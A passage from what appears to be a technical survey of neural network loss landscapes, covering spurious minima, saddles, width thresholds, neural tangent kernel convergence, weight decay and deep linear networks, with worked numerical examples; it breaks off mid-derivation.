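For ReLU, the second condition means that every new neuron receives a positive input from every training example. Tanh is not exactly linear on any interval, so the result holds only approximately, and the approximation improves as the new neurons' inputs get closer to zero. The theorem covers layers added at fixed width, so it does not apply to the network with three layers of five neurons in the table above, which no longer has a layer of 15.

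A small example shows what lifting does. Let the training examples be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and start with a straight line, a network with no hidden layer. The best line is y = ½x − ⅙, and its squared errors add up to ⅙. Now insert one ReLU neuron:

f(x) = a·max(0, cx + d) + e.

With c = 1, a = ½ and e = −⅙ − d/2, the network gives the same three outputs for every d > 0, and each of these settings is a critical point. The outputs stay the same only on and near the training inputs, since the new function is flat for x below −d. A wider range of training inputs restricts d more. For example, adding a training example at x = −2 would require d > 2. Bai and colleagues prove in general that adding training data can only shrink the set of lifted points.

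They also report that lifting turns local minima into strict saddles. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of two neurons until the gradient was very small, and found no negative eigenvalues in the Hessian. The Hessian had one negative eigenvalue after they inserted one layer and two after they inserted two. There is reason to doubt this numerical observation. If the new neurons are strictly inside the linear piece of the activation, they stay there under small changes to the weights, so the new layer acts like a layer with no activation. By the argument given earlier, local minima then lift to local minima. The starting points were only approximately critical, with absolute derivatives summing to about 0.0001, and even a small leftover gradient can produce negative eigenvalues once two weight matrices multiply each other.

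Extra depth can still make it possible to escape the local minimum in two ways. The first is at the edge of the lifted set. In the example, d can shrink to 0 without changing the loss. Below 0, the first training example falls on the flat part of the ReLU, so the fitted line can bend. At d = −0.1 and e = −0.117, the sum of squared errors is 0.153, down from 0.167. The loss can then keep falling until a = 1, d = −1 and e = 0 fit all three examples exactly.

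Spare neurons are the other way an added layer can turn a local minimum into a saddle. Suppose the inserted layer has a second neuron whose weights and bias are all zero. Setting its incoming weight to 0.1, its bias to −0.1 and its outgoing weight to 0.1 raises the prediction at x = 2 by 0.01 and leaves the other two predictions unchanged, which lowers the loss. Smaller changes of this kind also lower the loss, so the lifted point is now a saddle. Fukumizu and Amari proved a similar result for width, that adding a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero and no incoming weights except a bias always gives a saddle.

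Both splitting a neuron and lifting the network by adding a layer can turn a suboptimal local minimum into a saddle, but neither always does. Splitting preserves the network's function on every input and works with any differentiable activation. Lifting preserves the function only around the training data and requires the new layer to be almost linear there.

Deep networks come close to lifted points in training. In experiments by Bai and colleagues (2022), a tanh network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons stalled at the same loss as a network with one hidden layer. The two networks had nearly the same output, and the first two hidden layers of the deeper one were almost linear during the stall. When they trained a network to such a stall on 70 examples and then switched to 80 or 100, it escaped sooner. In a network with ten hidden layers trained on MNIST, they merged five almost linear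 layers into their neighbours. Test accuracy was 95.4% before the merge and 95.27% after it and some further training.

### Minima that have a way out

In the line example, the points with d > 0 are local minima, but the loss can decrease from the edge of this set. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, call a connected set of local minima with equal loss non-attracting if, arbitrarily close to it, there are points from which a path leads to lower loss without ever rising. They illustrate this with the function x²(1 − y²). All points with x = 0 and y between −1 and 1 are local minima, but beyond y = 1 the function falls on both sides of the line x = 0. The loss around a split neuron with positive H has the same shape, since substituting y = 2λ − 1 turns the loss change ½λ(1 − λ)hδ² into (h/8)δ²(1 − y²).

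Splitting a neuron creates a path to lower loss for any H, as long as some single neuron could reduce the errors. Moving λ to 1 leaves the loss unchanged and gives one copy an outgoing weight of zero. That copy's incoming weights can then change without affecting the network's output, until the copy's output correlates with the remaining errors. A small outgoing weight of the right sign then lowers the loss. The path does not necessarily lead to a global minimum.

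Petzka and Sminchisescu used splitting to build spurious minima in a deep network whose hidden layers each had more neurons than there were training examples. They generated 20 examples with a network that had two hidden layers of five sigmoid neurons. Then they trained a network with one neuron in each hidden layer to a local minimum with a total loss of 4.817, and added 20 neurons to each layer by repeated splitting. The enlarged network has 504 weights, not counting biases, and could fit all 20 examples exactly, but it is at a spurious minimum. None of 5,000 random directions lowered the loss. When they moved along a flat direction, they reached a saddle, where a known direction did lower it.

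They found that building a local minimum by splitting a neuron becomes harder with depth. A neuron in an early layer usually feeds several neurons in the next, as a neuron does in a network with several outputs. For its split to give a minimum, the inner Hessian condition must hold and the contribution that reaches it through each of those neurons must be zero. If any of these contributions is nonzero, the split point is a saddle. In their example the condition held because each layer started with a single neuron. They consider it conceivable that spurious minima with high loss are extremely rare in large networks, but the argument covers only minima built by splitting. They also prove that if one hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples and later layers do not get wider, every spurious minimum belongs to a non-attracting region.

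### Why descent may miss the exit

Gradient descent may never take the way out, as with the single ReLU neuron earlier. Without noise, it stays on any plateau of local minima it reaches, and after a small push it tends to return, perhaps to a slightly different point. Petzka and Sminchisescu conclude that a proof that training succeeds must use the algorithm, the starting weights or the data, as well as the shape of the loss.

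Noise in the updates helps training escape a spurious minimum made by splitting a neuron, but the escape can take a very long time. Fukumizu and Amari started a network with three hidden neurons close to such a minimum and updated the weights after each of 100 training examples in turn. The error barely moved for about 50,000 passes through the data, or five million updates, and then dropped suddenly. The weights had drifted at random along the segment of minima until they reached the part of the line made up of saddles. Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari, in *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*, also attribute slow learning to regions of this kind, which attract the weights during training.

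These results also cover only the critical points that a large network inherits from smaller ones. The larger network has others of its own, possibly including spurious minima in which no neuron is redundant. The experiments on small ReLU networks mentioned earlier suggest that such minima can matter in practice.

How often training reaches the inherited points depends on the initial weights. Petzka and Sminchisescu argue that with proper initialisation the chance of ending in one of the minima they construct is vanishingly small, because all the copies would need identical incoming weights. Bai and colleagues observed stalls when the initial weights were small, but the networks eventually got past them.

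## Why width removes bad valleys, and how much is needed

Splitting a neuron changes the landscape around one critical point, while a layer with at least as many neurons as training examples (m ≥ n) changes the whole landscape. For almost every setting of the weights below such a layer, the layer's outputs on the n examples are linearly independent, so the weights above it can combine them into any n target values. The loss is also convex in the output weights when the other weights are fixed. Therefore, from almost anywhere, moving the output weights alone can lower the loss steadily to its minimum.

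### The proof for one hidden layer

Take a network with m hidden neurons and one output, f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼφ(wⱼ·x), and let the loss be the sum of squared errors. Let Z be the matrix of the hidden layer's outputs, or features, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, so that Zᵢⱼ = φ(wⱼ·xᵢ). The network's outputs on the training data are then Zv, and the loss is ‖Zv − y‖².

Suppose Z has rank n, which is possible only if m ≥ n. Then some v* satisfies Zv* = y. Move the output weights along the straight line vₜ = (1 − t)v + tv*. All the errors shrink in proportion,

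Zvₜ − y = (1 − t)(Zv − y),

so the loss is (1 − t)² times its starting value and falls to zero as t goes from 0 to 1.

The remaining settings are those where Z has rank below n. When m = n, Z is square and has rank n exactly when its determinant is not zero. With more neurons, Z has rank n if some n of them give a non-zero determinant. If the activation is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, as tanh and the logistic function do, the determinant is an analytic function of the hidden weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where random weights fall with probability zero. So if a single setting gives a non-zero determinant, almost all settings do.

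Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, construct such a setting for neurons with biases. They choose a direction along which no two examples coincide and number the examples in order along it. They then make neuron j a steep logistic function whose output is near 1 for examples before the jth, near 0 for those after it, and in between at the jth. As the steepness grows, Z approaches a triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which therefore has a nonzero determinant.

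For example, suppose two neurons with activation φ(z) = eᶻ are trained on the examples (1, 1) and (2, 0). If both hidden weights are 0, every feature is 1 and Z has rank 1. With both output weights at ¼, the network outputs ½ for both examples and the loss is 0.5. Raising the second hidden weight, w₂, to 0.1 changes that neuron's features to 1.105 and 1.221 and raises the loss to 0.533. But Z now has rank 2, and the output weights 10.5 and −8.6 fit both examples, so the loss falls to zero along the straight line to those weights. If w₂ rises only to 0.01, the fit needs output weights of 100.5 and −98.5. A falling path exists after any nonzero change to w₂, but it gets longer as the change gets smaller.

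This rules out bad basins. If one existed, the loss on a wall around it would exceed the loss inside by some margin. A small enough perturbation of a point in the basin would raise the loss by less than this margin, and a falling path would then lead from the perturbed point to a global minimum. That path would have to cross the wall, which is impossible because the loss along it stays below the loss on the wall. The argument does not rule out spurious minima, because the perturbation may raise the loss.

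The first premise can fail. Identical inputs always have identical features, and without an activation the rank of Z cannot exceed the input dimension. Li and colleagues give a less obvious case, the activation φ(z) = zᵖ in a network with a one-dimensional input and no biases. Each neuron's features are then a multiple of every other neuron's, so Z has rank 1 at any width.

### Deeper networks

If the wide layer is the last hidden layer, the same argument works at any depth, since only the output weights need to change. Li and colleagues prove that a fully connected network has no bad basins if its last hidden layer has at least n neurons, the loss is convex in the output, and some input coordinate has a different value for every example. The activation can be any continuous function, including ReLU. They approximate the activation by analytic functions and show that a limit of landscapes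 without bad basins has no bad basins. Spurious minima can still appear in the limit, because a gentle slope can flatten into a plateau.

A wide layer lower down is harder to handle because the loss is not convex in the weights of several layers together. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, handles this by working backwards from the output. This requires the layers above the wide one to get strictly narrower, and the activation to be strictly monotonic and take every real value, like leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. Given any desired outputs for the n examples, one can compute what the layer below must produce, invert the activation, and repeat down to the weights just above the wide layer. The outputs can therefore follow any path, including the straight line to the best outputs, along which a convex loss does not rise.

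This needs linearly independent features in the wide layer, and Nguyen shows how to get them almost without raising the loss. If one neuron's features are a linear combination of the others', the other neurons can take over its contribution to the next layer. Its bias can then change without affecting the loss until its features are independent of the rest. There are therefore no bad valleys, meaning that from any weights one can bring the loss as close to its minimum as one likes without raising it by more than an arbitrarily small amount along the way.

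More width also connects the valleys. The network with two weights has m = n = 1, and its global minima form two separate branches, which a second neuron would connect. Nguyen proves that every sublevel set is connected if the first hidden layer has at least 2n neurons and the later layers get narrower. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), he reduced this requirement to a single layer of n + 1 neurons in 2021. The table summarises the 2019 results and those of Li and colleagues.

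| Source | Width | Activation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | One layer ≥ n, strictly narrower layers above it | Leaky ReLU and similar | No bad valleys |
| Nguyen | First hidden layer ≥ 2n, strictly narrower layers above it | Leaky ReLU and similar | Connected sublevel sets |
| Nguyen | Every hidden layer ≥ n | ReLU also allowed | No bad valleys |
| Nguyen | Every hidden layer ≥ 2n | ReLU also allowed | Connected sublevel sets |
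| Li and colleagues | Last hidden layer ≥ n | Any continuous function | No bad basins |
| Li and colleagues | One layer ≥ n, no layer above it wider than the one before | Any continuous function, but monotonic above the wide layer | No bad basins |

Nguyen and Hein tried to prove something stronger, that critical points themselves are global minima. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with an analytic, strictly increasing activation and a hidden layer of at least n − 1 neurons, to which the bias adds one more feature. A critical point is a global minimum if it meets two conditions:

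1. The weight matrices from the second layer above the wide one onwards have full column rank, which requires these layers not to get wider.
2. The Hessian restricted to some of the layers above the wide one, including the first of them, has no zero eigenvalue.

The second condition means that the theorem applies only when the wide layer has exactly n − 1 neurons. Each neuron just above a layer of m neurons has m + 1 incoming weights, counting its bias, and these affect the training loss only through the neuron's inputs on the n examples. If m ≥ n, some change to the weights leaves all n inputs unchanged, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue.

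A lemma in the same paper extends to wider layers. A critical point is a global minimum if the wide layer's features, together with the bias, have rank n and the weight matrices above that layer meet the first condition. At a critical point, the gradient for the weights just above the wide layer is zero. This gradient is the transposed feature matrix times a matrix of error signals, so full rank forces the error signals to be zero. The same reasoning, applied layer by layer, shows that the error signals at the output are also zero. Spurious minima can therefore exist only where the features or the upper weights lose rank. Such parameter settings have measure zero, but the set of all critical points may too, so gradient descent, which moves toward critical points, could still end at a spurious minimum.

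### One neuron too few

Li and colleagues also show that the threshold m ≥ n cannot be lowered in general. For any n distinct one-dimensional inputs, they choose targets and an activation for which a network with one hidden layer of n − 1 neurons and no biases has a strict spurious minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss.

The features of each neuron form a vector with n entries. With n − 1 neurons, these vectors lie in a hyperplane, a flat sheet through the origin that divides the n-dimensional output space in two. Li and colleagues choose the slope and curvature of the activation so that a small change to any hidden weight moves its vector to the same side of the sheet. If all the output weights are positive, the network's output can only stay on the sheet or move to that side. They place the targets on the other side, directly opposite the current output, so any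 small change moves the output further from them. With n neurons, the vectors can span the whole space, and this construction is impossible.

Their numerical example has one neuron, f(x) = vφ(wx), with the Swish activation φ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The inputs are 0.1, 2 and 3, and the targets are −99.95, −1.18 and 6.51. There is a strict local minimum at w = v = 1, where the sum of squared errors is about 10,000. At w = −12.8 and v = 359, it is about 44. The proof shows that such cases exist but not that they are common, because the general theorem uses targets and an activation chosen to produce them.

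### Spurious minima at any width

The false theorem mentioned earlier, that a hidden layer of at least n sigmoid neurons rules out spurious minima, comes from a 1995 paper by Yu and Chen. Its only condition on the data was that the examples all differ from one another in one coordinate. The result appeared in surveys and inspired attempts to extend it to deep networks. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, also expected it to generalise. They proved versions of it for one and two examples, but the proof failed for three examples and three neurons, which led them to a counterexample.

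A small case shows how such minima arise. Let the network be f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ exp(wⱼx), and let the inputs −1, 0 and 1 have targets 0, 3 and 0. Set every wⱼ to 0 and choose positive vⱼ that add up to 1. The network outputs 1 everywhere, the errors are 1, −2 and 1, and the loss is 6. For any weights, the outputs satisfy

f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) = Σⱼ vⱼ(exp(wⱼ) + exp(−wⱼ) − 2).

The right-hand side starts at zero and cannot become negative while the vⱼ stay positive. If the three outputs change by Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, the loss changes by 2(Δ₁ − 2Δ₂ + Δ₃) plus the sum of their squares, and neither part can be negative. The point is therefore a local minimum, however many neurons the layer has. It is spurious, because three neurons with hidden weights 0, 1 and −1 and output weights 8.52, −2.76 and −2.76 fit the data exactly.

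There is still a path to lower loss along which the loss never increases, as the theorems about valleys require when m ≥ 3. With two neurons, for instance, changing the output weights from (½, ½) to (2, −1) leaves the output unchanged, and setting the hidden weights to 0.25 and 0.5 then lowers the loss to 5.75. But gradient descent doesn't make the first change, because the loss is flat in that direction.

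Ding and colleagues prove three results of this kind. In the table, "generic" means all data except a set of measure zero, and d is the number of inputs.

| Activation | Depth and width | Inputs | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved somewhere, such as sigmoid, tanh or Swish | Any depth, any widths with at least 2 neurons in the last hidden layer | Generic, with n ≥ 3 and n > d²/2 + 3d/2 | Specially chosen |
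| Sigmoid | One hidden layer, m ≥ n > 5 | Generic, with d = 1 | A set of positive measure |
| Straight on some interval, such as ReLU or leaky ReLU | Any depth, every hidden layer wider than d | Generic | Generic, if the network can fit them |

More precisely, the first row needs a point near which the activation has two derivatives and at which its value, slope and curvature are all non-zero. Every continuous function can be approximated arbitrarily closely by functions of this kind, which is why the title refers to almost all activations. The first row also requires special targets. In the exponential example, the targets at −1 and 1 must be equal for the errors to balance. The sigmoid result removes this restriction, so excluding special targets cannot save the 1995 theorem.

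Spurious minima may still be rare. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023) divide the weight space of a ReLU network into regions according to which neurons are active on which examples. The loss is smooth within each region. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to all the weights, and r the vector of errors. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to Jᵀr, so if J has rank n, the gradient is zero only when every error is zero. The paper proves that most regions contain no bad minima, whether measured by number or by volume. In its experiments, the share of regions where J has full rank changes sharply with over-parameterisation. Full rank requires at least n weights, which a network can have with far fewer than n neurons if each neuron has many inputs. These results do not determine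 where training ends up, because gradient descent does not visit regions in proportion to their volume.

### Very wide networks

The existence of a path does not bound how long descent takes. In the one-hidden-layer proof, the squared length of the gradient for the output weights is at least 4s² times the loss, where s is the smallest singular value of Z and measures how far the features are from linear dependence. If s stays fixed, descent with infinitesimal steps reduces the loss at least as fast as e^(−4s²t). In the numerical example with two exponential neurons, 4s² is about 0.011 after the nudge to w₂ = 0.1 and about 0.0001 after the nudge to 0.01. The bound therefore guarantees fast training only if the features stay far from linear dependence.

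Extra width can provide this. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the standard tool, the neural tangent kernel, in 2018. It is the n × n matrix K whose entry for examples i and j is the dot product of the gradients of f(xᵢ) and f(xⱼ) with respect to all the weights. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss and infinitesimal steps, the errors follow

dr/dt = −Kr.

If the smallest eigenvalue of K never falls below some λ > 0, the sum of squared errors shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt).

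K normally changes as the weights move. If we multiply the network's output by 1/√m and increase m, each weight has to move by only about 1/√m to change the output by a fixed amount, because the small changes add up. K then hardly changes, and the network is close to its linear approximation at the starting point, f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x)·(θ − θ₀). The approximation is non-linear in x but linear in the weights, so the loss is convex in them. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes training in this regime, which theorists also call lazy training, as a convex problem for that reason.

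The theory now has a computer-checked version. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proves in the proof assistant Lean that a sufficiently wide two-layer tanh network satisfies

‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖²e^(−λ₀t/2)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initial weights. The biases stay fixed, the neurons start in pairs with opposite signs, and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel. The only assumption about the data is that λ₀ is positive. With λ₀ = 0.1, for example, the squared error falls by a factor of 100 by time 92. Writing out the proof also exposed waste in a standard estimate of the width. In numerical tests, a sharper estimate reduced the width needed for one step of the argument by factors between 36 and 121.

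Early proofs for deep networks needed enormous widths. Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, list results that require the width of every hidden layer to grow as n⁴, n⁸ or n²⁴, where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, n⁸ is 10²⁴ neurons per layer. Classification can need much less width. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) cites a requirement of only a power of a logarithm for two-layer ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss.

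Nguyen and Mondelli reduce the requirement to one wide layer. Their network has at least n neurons in the first hidden layer. Widths never increase after the second layer, and these later layers can have a fixed size. The activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU. The first-layer weights start random, the second-layer weights start near zero, and the later matrices start large and well conditioned. This initialization makes the features independent, keeps the initial error moderate, and lets the upper layers pass error signals down without losing them. They prove that the weights move too little to change this, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the loss by at most a fixed factor below 1.

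With a more common initialisation, in which each weight has variance one over the width of the previous layer, the first layer needs on the order of n² neurons. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with depth, so in this theory extra layers only increase the required width. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, extended the approach to deep ReLU networks with one layer of linear, quadratic or cubic width, depending on the initialisation. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) lowers the width sufficient for a well-conditioned tangent kernel at initialisation to roughly n, times logarithms and a factor that depends on the data, but every layer needs this width.

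It is doubtful that practical networks train this way. *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets* (2025) objects that the weights in these proofs stay within a fixed distance of their starting point, which often does not happen in realistic training. Ding and colleagues make a similar objection, citing numerical evidence that practical training is not lazy. Theories that let the weights move far usually conclude less. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one block near the output to be wider than a certain multiple of n. It proves that gradient descent approaches a critical point, and that critical points outside an exceptional set are global minima, but not that descent always avoids the exceptional set. (A different scaling of infinitely wide networks makes the loss convex in the distribution of neurons, although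 individual neurons move far.)

### Students wider than their teachers

For the population loss in the teacher–student setting, the width m is naturally compared with the number of teacher neurons, k, rather than with n. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir studied students of the form f(x) = Σⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), with Gaussian inputs and teachers whose k weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

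They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for every combination of k and m up to 20. When a run stopped at a positive loss, they verified by computer-assisted proof that a true local minimum lay nearby. It was enough to show that the gradient was tiny, the curvature was positive in every direction, and the third derivatives were too small to cancel the curvature close by. The loss on a small sphere around the point was then higher than at its centre, so a minimum had to lie inside.

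"Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks" proves that spurious minima exist when the student and teacher have the same width, from 6 to 20 neurons, and in several cases where the student has one extra neuron, such as a teacher with 8 and a student with 9. In experiments, gradient descent reached these minima much less often with one extra neuron, and never with two or more. Safran and Shamir expected that larger networks might still have such minima.

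Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) give part of the explanation in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*. Under technical conditions that they checked numerically, adding a single neuron turns a spurious minimum of the narrower student into a saddle. But the wider student can still have other spurious minima, for example when k = 8 and m = 9. The loss is strongly convex around each global minimum when the student and teacher have equal widths, but not even convex there when the student has any extra neurons. With extra neurons, the standard inequality that would guarantee fast convergence, a lower bound on the gradient in terms of the loss, also fails near the global minima.

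*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) gives an exact account of these minima. It replaces the weights with the dot products among student and teacher vectors, which determine the population loss. Its equations group the minima into families by how many student neurons point away from their teacher neurons. The remaining neurons compensate for the errors of these reversed neurons, which brings the gradient to zero, so the reversed neurons never turn round. The team simulated 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 neurons. With 17 or 18 student neurons, runs ended at the loss levels the equations predict. With 19, nearly all ended close to zero loss. Extra neurons destabilise the families with few reversed neurons, but families with more reversed neurons can persist.

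No fixed number of extra neurons is enough for every teacher. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU neurons, pointing at 0°, 150° and 240°, for which the student has a spurious minimum at every width of three or more. The minimum is strict at width three and flat at larger widths. All the student's output weights are positive in this construction, so no neuron can subtract from the others, which is what allowed the escape in the exponential example. This result doesn't conflict with the experiments above, because those used teachers with perpendicular neurons, whereas this teacher's three neurons lie in a plane.

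### Weight decay

A penalty on the squared weights, known as weight decay, breaks the argument for m ≥ n. In the example with two exponential neurons, fitting the data after the nudge to 0.1 requires output weights of 10.5 and −8.6, whose squares sum to 184. With a penalty of 0.01 times the squared weights, the penalized loss is about 1.84 at the end of the path, compared with 0.53 at the start. The loss is still convex in the output weights, but the best output weights for the current features are no longer the best overall.

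*Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier and Bowditch, 2025) shows that weight decay raises the required width. In two-layer ReLU networks trained with it, spurious minima become a negligible fraction of all local minima once the width m is at least of the order of min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ), where n is the number of examples and d the number of input dimensions. For 100 examples and 10 input dimensions, that is about 10²⁰ neurons. The paper uses perpendicular input vectors to show that this much width can be necessary. Both nᵈ and 2ⁿ resemble bounds on the number of ways a ReLU neuron can divide n examples into active and inactive ones, so the condition roughly means starting with a neuron of every possible kind.

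Even then, the result helps only if the initial weights are large. With small initial weights, training can still end in a spurious minimum, because it does not sample the local minima evenly. Small initial weights are also the ones that let neurons move far enough to learn useful features.

The strength of the penalty must also match the width. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, consider two-layer ReLU networks with a penalty of β/2 times the squared weights and an output divided by a factor α that grows with the width m. To produce an output of fixed size, the products of the weights must add up to about α, which makes the penalty about αβ. If β shrinks more slowly than 1/α as the network widens, fitting the data eventually raises the penalty by more than it lowers the data loss. The only global minimum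 then has all weights equal to zero, so a network that reaches it has learned nothing. In their experiments with too large a β, SGD drove the weights to zero as predicted, but Adam and its variant AdamW did not.

For one-dimensional inputs and a β that is not too large, they also calculated the shape of the set of global minima. Without a penalty, the set has two pieces at m = 2 and is connected for m ≥ 3. It is unbounded and has dimension 2m − 2 in wide networks. With the penalty, the set is bounded and its dimension falls to m − 2, but it is still connected in wide networks.

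### Practical widths and arbitrary labels

Few practical networks have a fully connected layer as wide as their training set. Nguyen and Hein pointed to networks of the time that came fairly close, one with a layer of 10,000 neurons for 50,000 examples and another with 400,000 for 1.1 million. They conjectured that the landscape remains nearly as good when the layer is just short of the required width. Li and colleagues noted that the image networks VGG and Inception have 3 million and 1.3 million neurons in their widest layers, more than the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet. But neurons in these convolutional layers share weights, and the theorems above assume that each neuron has its own. A fully connected first layer with 1.2 million neurons would need about 180 billion weights for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels.

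Fitting the data does not require this much width. Nguyen and Mondelli cite a proof that a three-layer network with about √n neurons in each layer can memorise n examples. The proofs about valleys use m ≥ n because it lets one layer do all the fitting, but other routes to a low loss may still exist in narrower networks. The strict minimum at n − 1 neurons shows only that no general guarantee is possible below the threshold.

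One can also ask how high the barriers are at a given width, rather than look for a threshold. For networks with one hidden layer, *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) bounds how far the loss must rise on the best path between any two points whose loss is below a given level. Experiments also support a gradual effect of width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that in sufficiently wide networks, the straight line between two separately trained solutions has low loss once the outputs are rescaled.

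A deeper objection is that the theorems hold for any labels. The first premise concerns only the inputs, so a wide network has the same guarantee whether the labels are correct or random. The theorems therefore cannot explain why some tasks are easier to train on than others, or why networks much narrower than n do well on natural data. They also give no information about error on new examples, since a network that fits random labels has learned nothing that helps it predict the labels of new examples.

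The labels can affect how fast the training error shrinks. In the kernel regime, the error along each eigenvector of K shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Suppose K has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and 95% of the squared error lies along the first eigenvector. By time 5, about 4.5% of the squared error remains. A bound based on the smallest eigenvalue, which must allow for the worst labels, guarantees only that at most about 90% remains. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) finds a similar gap in real training, where the standard bound is nearly flat while the loss falls quickly, and derives a tighter bound from the alignment of the labels with the kernel. For deep networks with a single wide layer, Nguyen and Mondelli described proving a convergence result that depends on label quality as an open problem.

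## Depth without nonlinearity: deep linear networks

A deep linear network has no activations and computes f(x) = W_L⋯W₁x. Extra layers add no new functions, so these networks isolate the effect of depth. Only narrow layers restrict what they can represent, because the rank of a product of matrices cannot exceed the smallest width. For example, a network with four inputs, four outputs and a hidden layer of two neurons can represent only matrices of rank 2 or less. A hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output is a bottleneck. A network without a bottleneck can represent every linear function, whatever its depth. If there is a bottleneck, adding layers at least as wide as the bottleneck doesn't change which functions the network can represent. Depth then changes only how the parameters map to functions.

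### Local minima at any depth

Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that, under some conditions on the data, two-layer linear networks trained with squared error have no spurious minima, and they conjectured the same for deeper ones. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved the conjecture, and also that every critical point other than a global minimum is a saddle. Three later papers needed fewer conditions: *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (Lu and Kawaguchi, 2017), *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017), and *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (Zhang, 2020).

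In the table, the columns of X are the training inputs and the columns of Y are the targets. The matrix Σ is ŶŶᵀ, where Ŷ holds the outputs of the best linear fit to the data. The conclusion in every row is that all local minima are global.

| Source | Loss | Network | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Hornik | Squared error | Two layers, as many outputs as inputs, narrower hidden layer | XXᵀ and XYᵀ invertible, eigenvalues of Σ all different |
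| Kawaguchi | Squared error | Any depth and widths, no more outputs than inputs | XXᵀ and XYᵀ of full rank, eigenvalues of Σ all different |
| Lu and Kawaguchi | Squared error | Any depth and widths | X and Y of full row rank |
| Laurent and von Brecht | Any convex, differentiable loss | Any depth, no bottleneck | None |
| Zhang | Squared error | Any depth and widths | None |
| Zhang | Any convex, differentiable loss | Any depth and widths | The two-layer network with the same smallest width has no spurious minima |

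Zhang's proof reduces the deep problem to a two-layer one. It splits the network at its narrowest layer, of width d, and multiplies the matrices on each side to get A = W_L⋯W_{j+1} above the split and B = W_j⋯W₁ below it. Suppose the deep network is at a local minimum.

1. With the lower layers fixed, the upper layers form a network without a bottleneck. By Laurent and von Brecht's theorem, A is then the best possible matrix for this B. In the same way, B is the best possible matrix for this A.
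2. Unless AB is already a global minimum, A and B both have full rank d.
3. Because of the full rank, a small change to W_L alone can produce any small change in A, and a small change to W₁ alone can produce any small change in B. If a small move could lower the loss of the two-layer network, a small move could also lower the loss of the deep one. So (A, B) is a local minimum of the two-layer network.

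The second step, which is the hardest, extends an argument by Laurent and von Brecht. The loss ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², whose gradient is zero at the origin, illustrates the argument. Changing w₂ and w₃ to a small ε > 0 leaves the loss at ½, because w₁ is still zero. If the origin were a local minimum, the nearby point (0, ε, ε) would be one too, since it has the same loss. But the derivative with respect to w₁ is −ε² there, so that point is not critical, and the origin must be a saddle.

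Lu and Kawaguchi reduce the problem further, to finding a single matrix R that minimises ‖RX − Y‖² subject to rank(R) ≤ d. They show that each local minimum of the deep network has the same loss as some local minimum of this one-layer problem, and that the one-layer problem has no spurious minima.

These theorems show that depth creates no bad minima. They do not show that it removes any, because the one-layer problem had none. Without a bottleneck its loss is convex, and with a bottleneck and squared error it still has no spurious minima. Zhang's reduction also works in the other direction: if the two-layer network has a spurious minimum, so does every deeper network with the same smallest width. (Tree tensor networks extend the idea of multiplying weights layer by layer to functions that are not linear.)

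Depth can even create a bad minimum if the loss has kinks. In an example by Laurent and von Brecht, the network has one input and two outputs x and y, and the loss is |x| + max(0, 1 − y). A one-layer network can raise y to 1. A two-layer network with one hidden neuron can get stuck where the first weight is 0 and the output weights are (1, 0). Changing the first weight to a small number a raises |x| by about |a|, but changes y only by a times the second output weight, which is also small near this point. Every small move therefore raises the loss or leaves it the same.

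### The flat saddle at the origin

The cost of depth lies in the saddles. Take a chain of L weights with the loss F = ½(P − 1)², where P = w₁w₂⋯w_L. Its derivatives are

∂F/∂wⱼ = (P − 1)·∏_{i≠j} wᵢ,

∂²F/∂wⱼ² = (∏_{i≠j} wᵢ)²,

∂²F/∂wⱼ∂wₖ = ∏_{i≠j} wᵢ · ∏_{i≠k} wᵢ + (P − 1)·∏_{i≠j,k} wᵢ.

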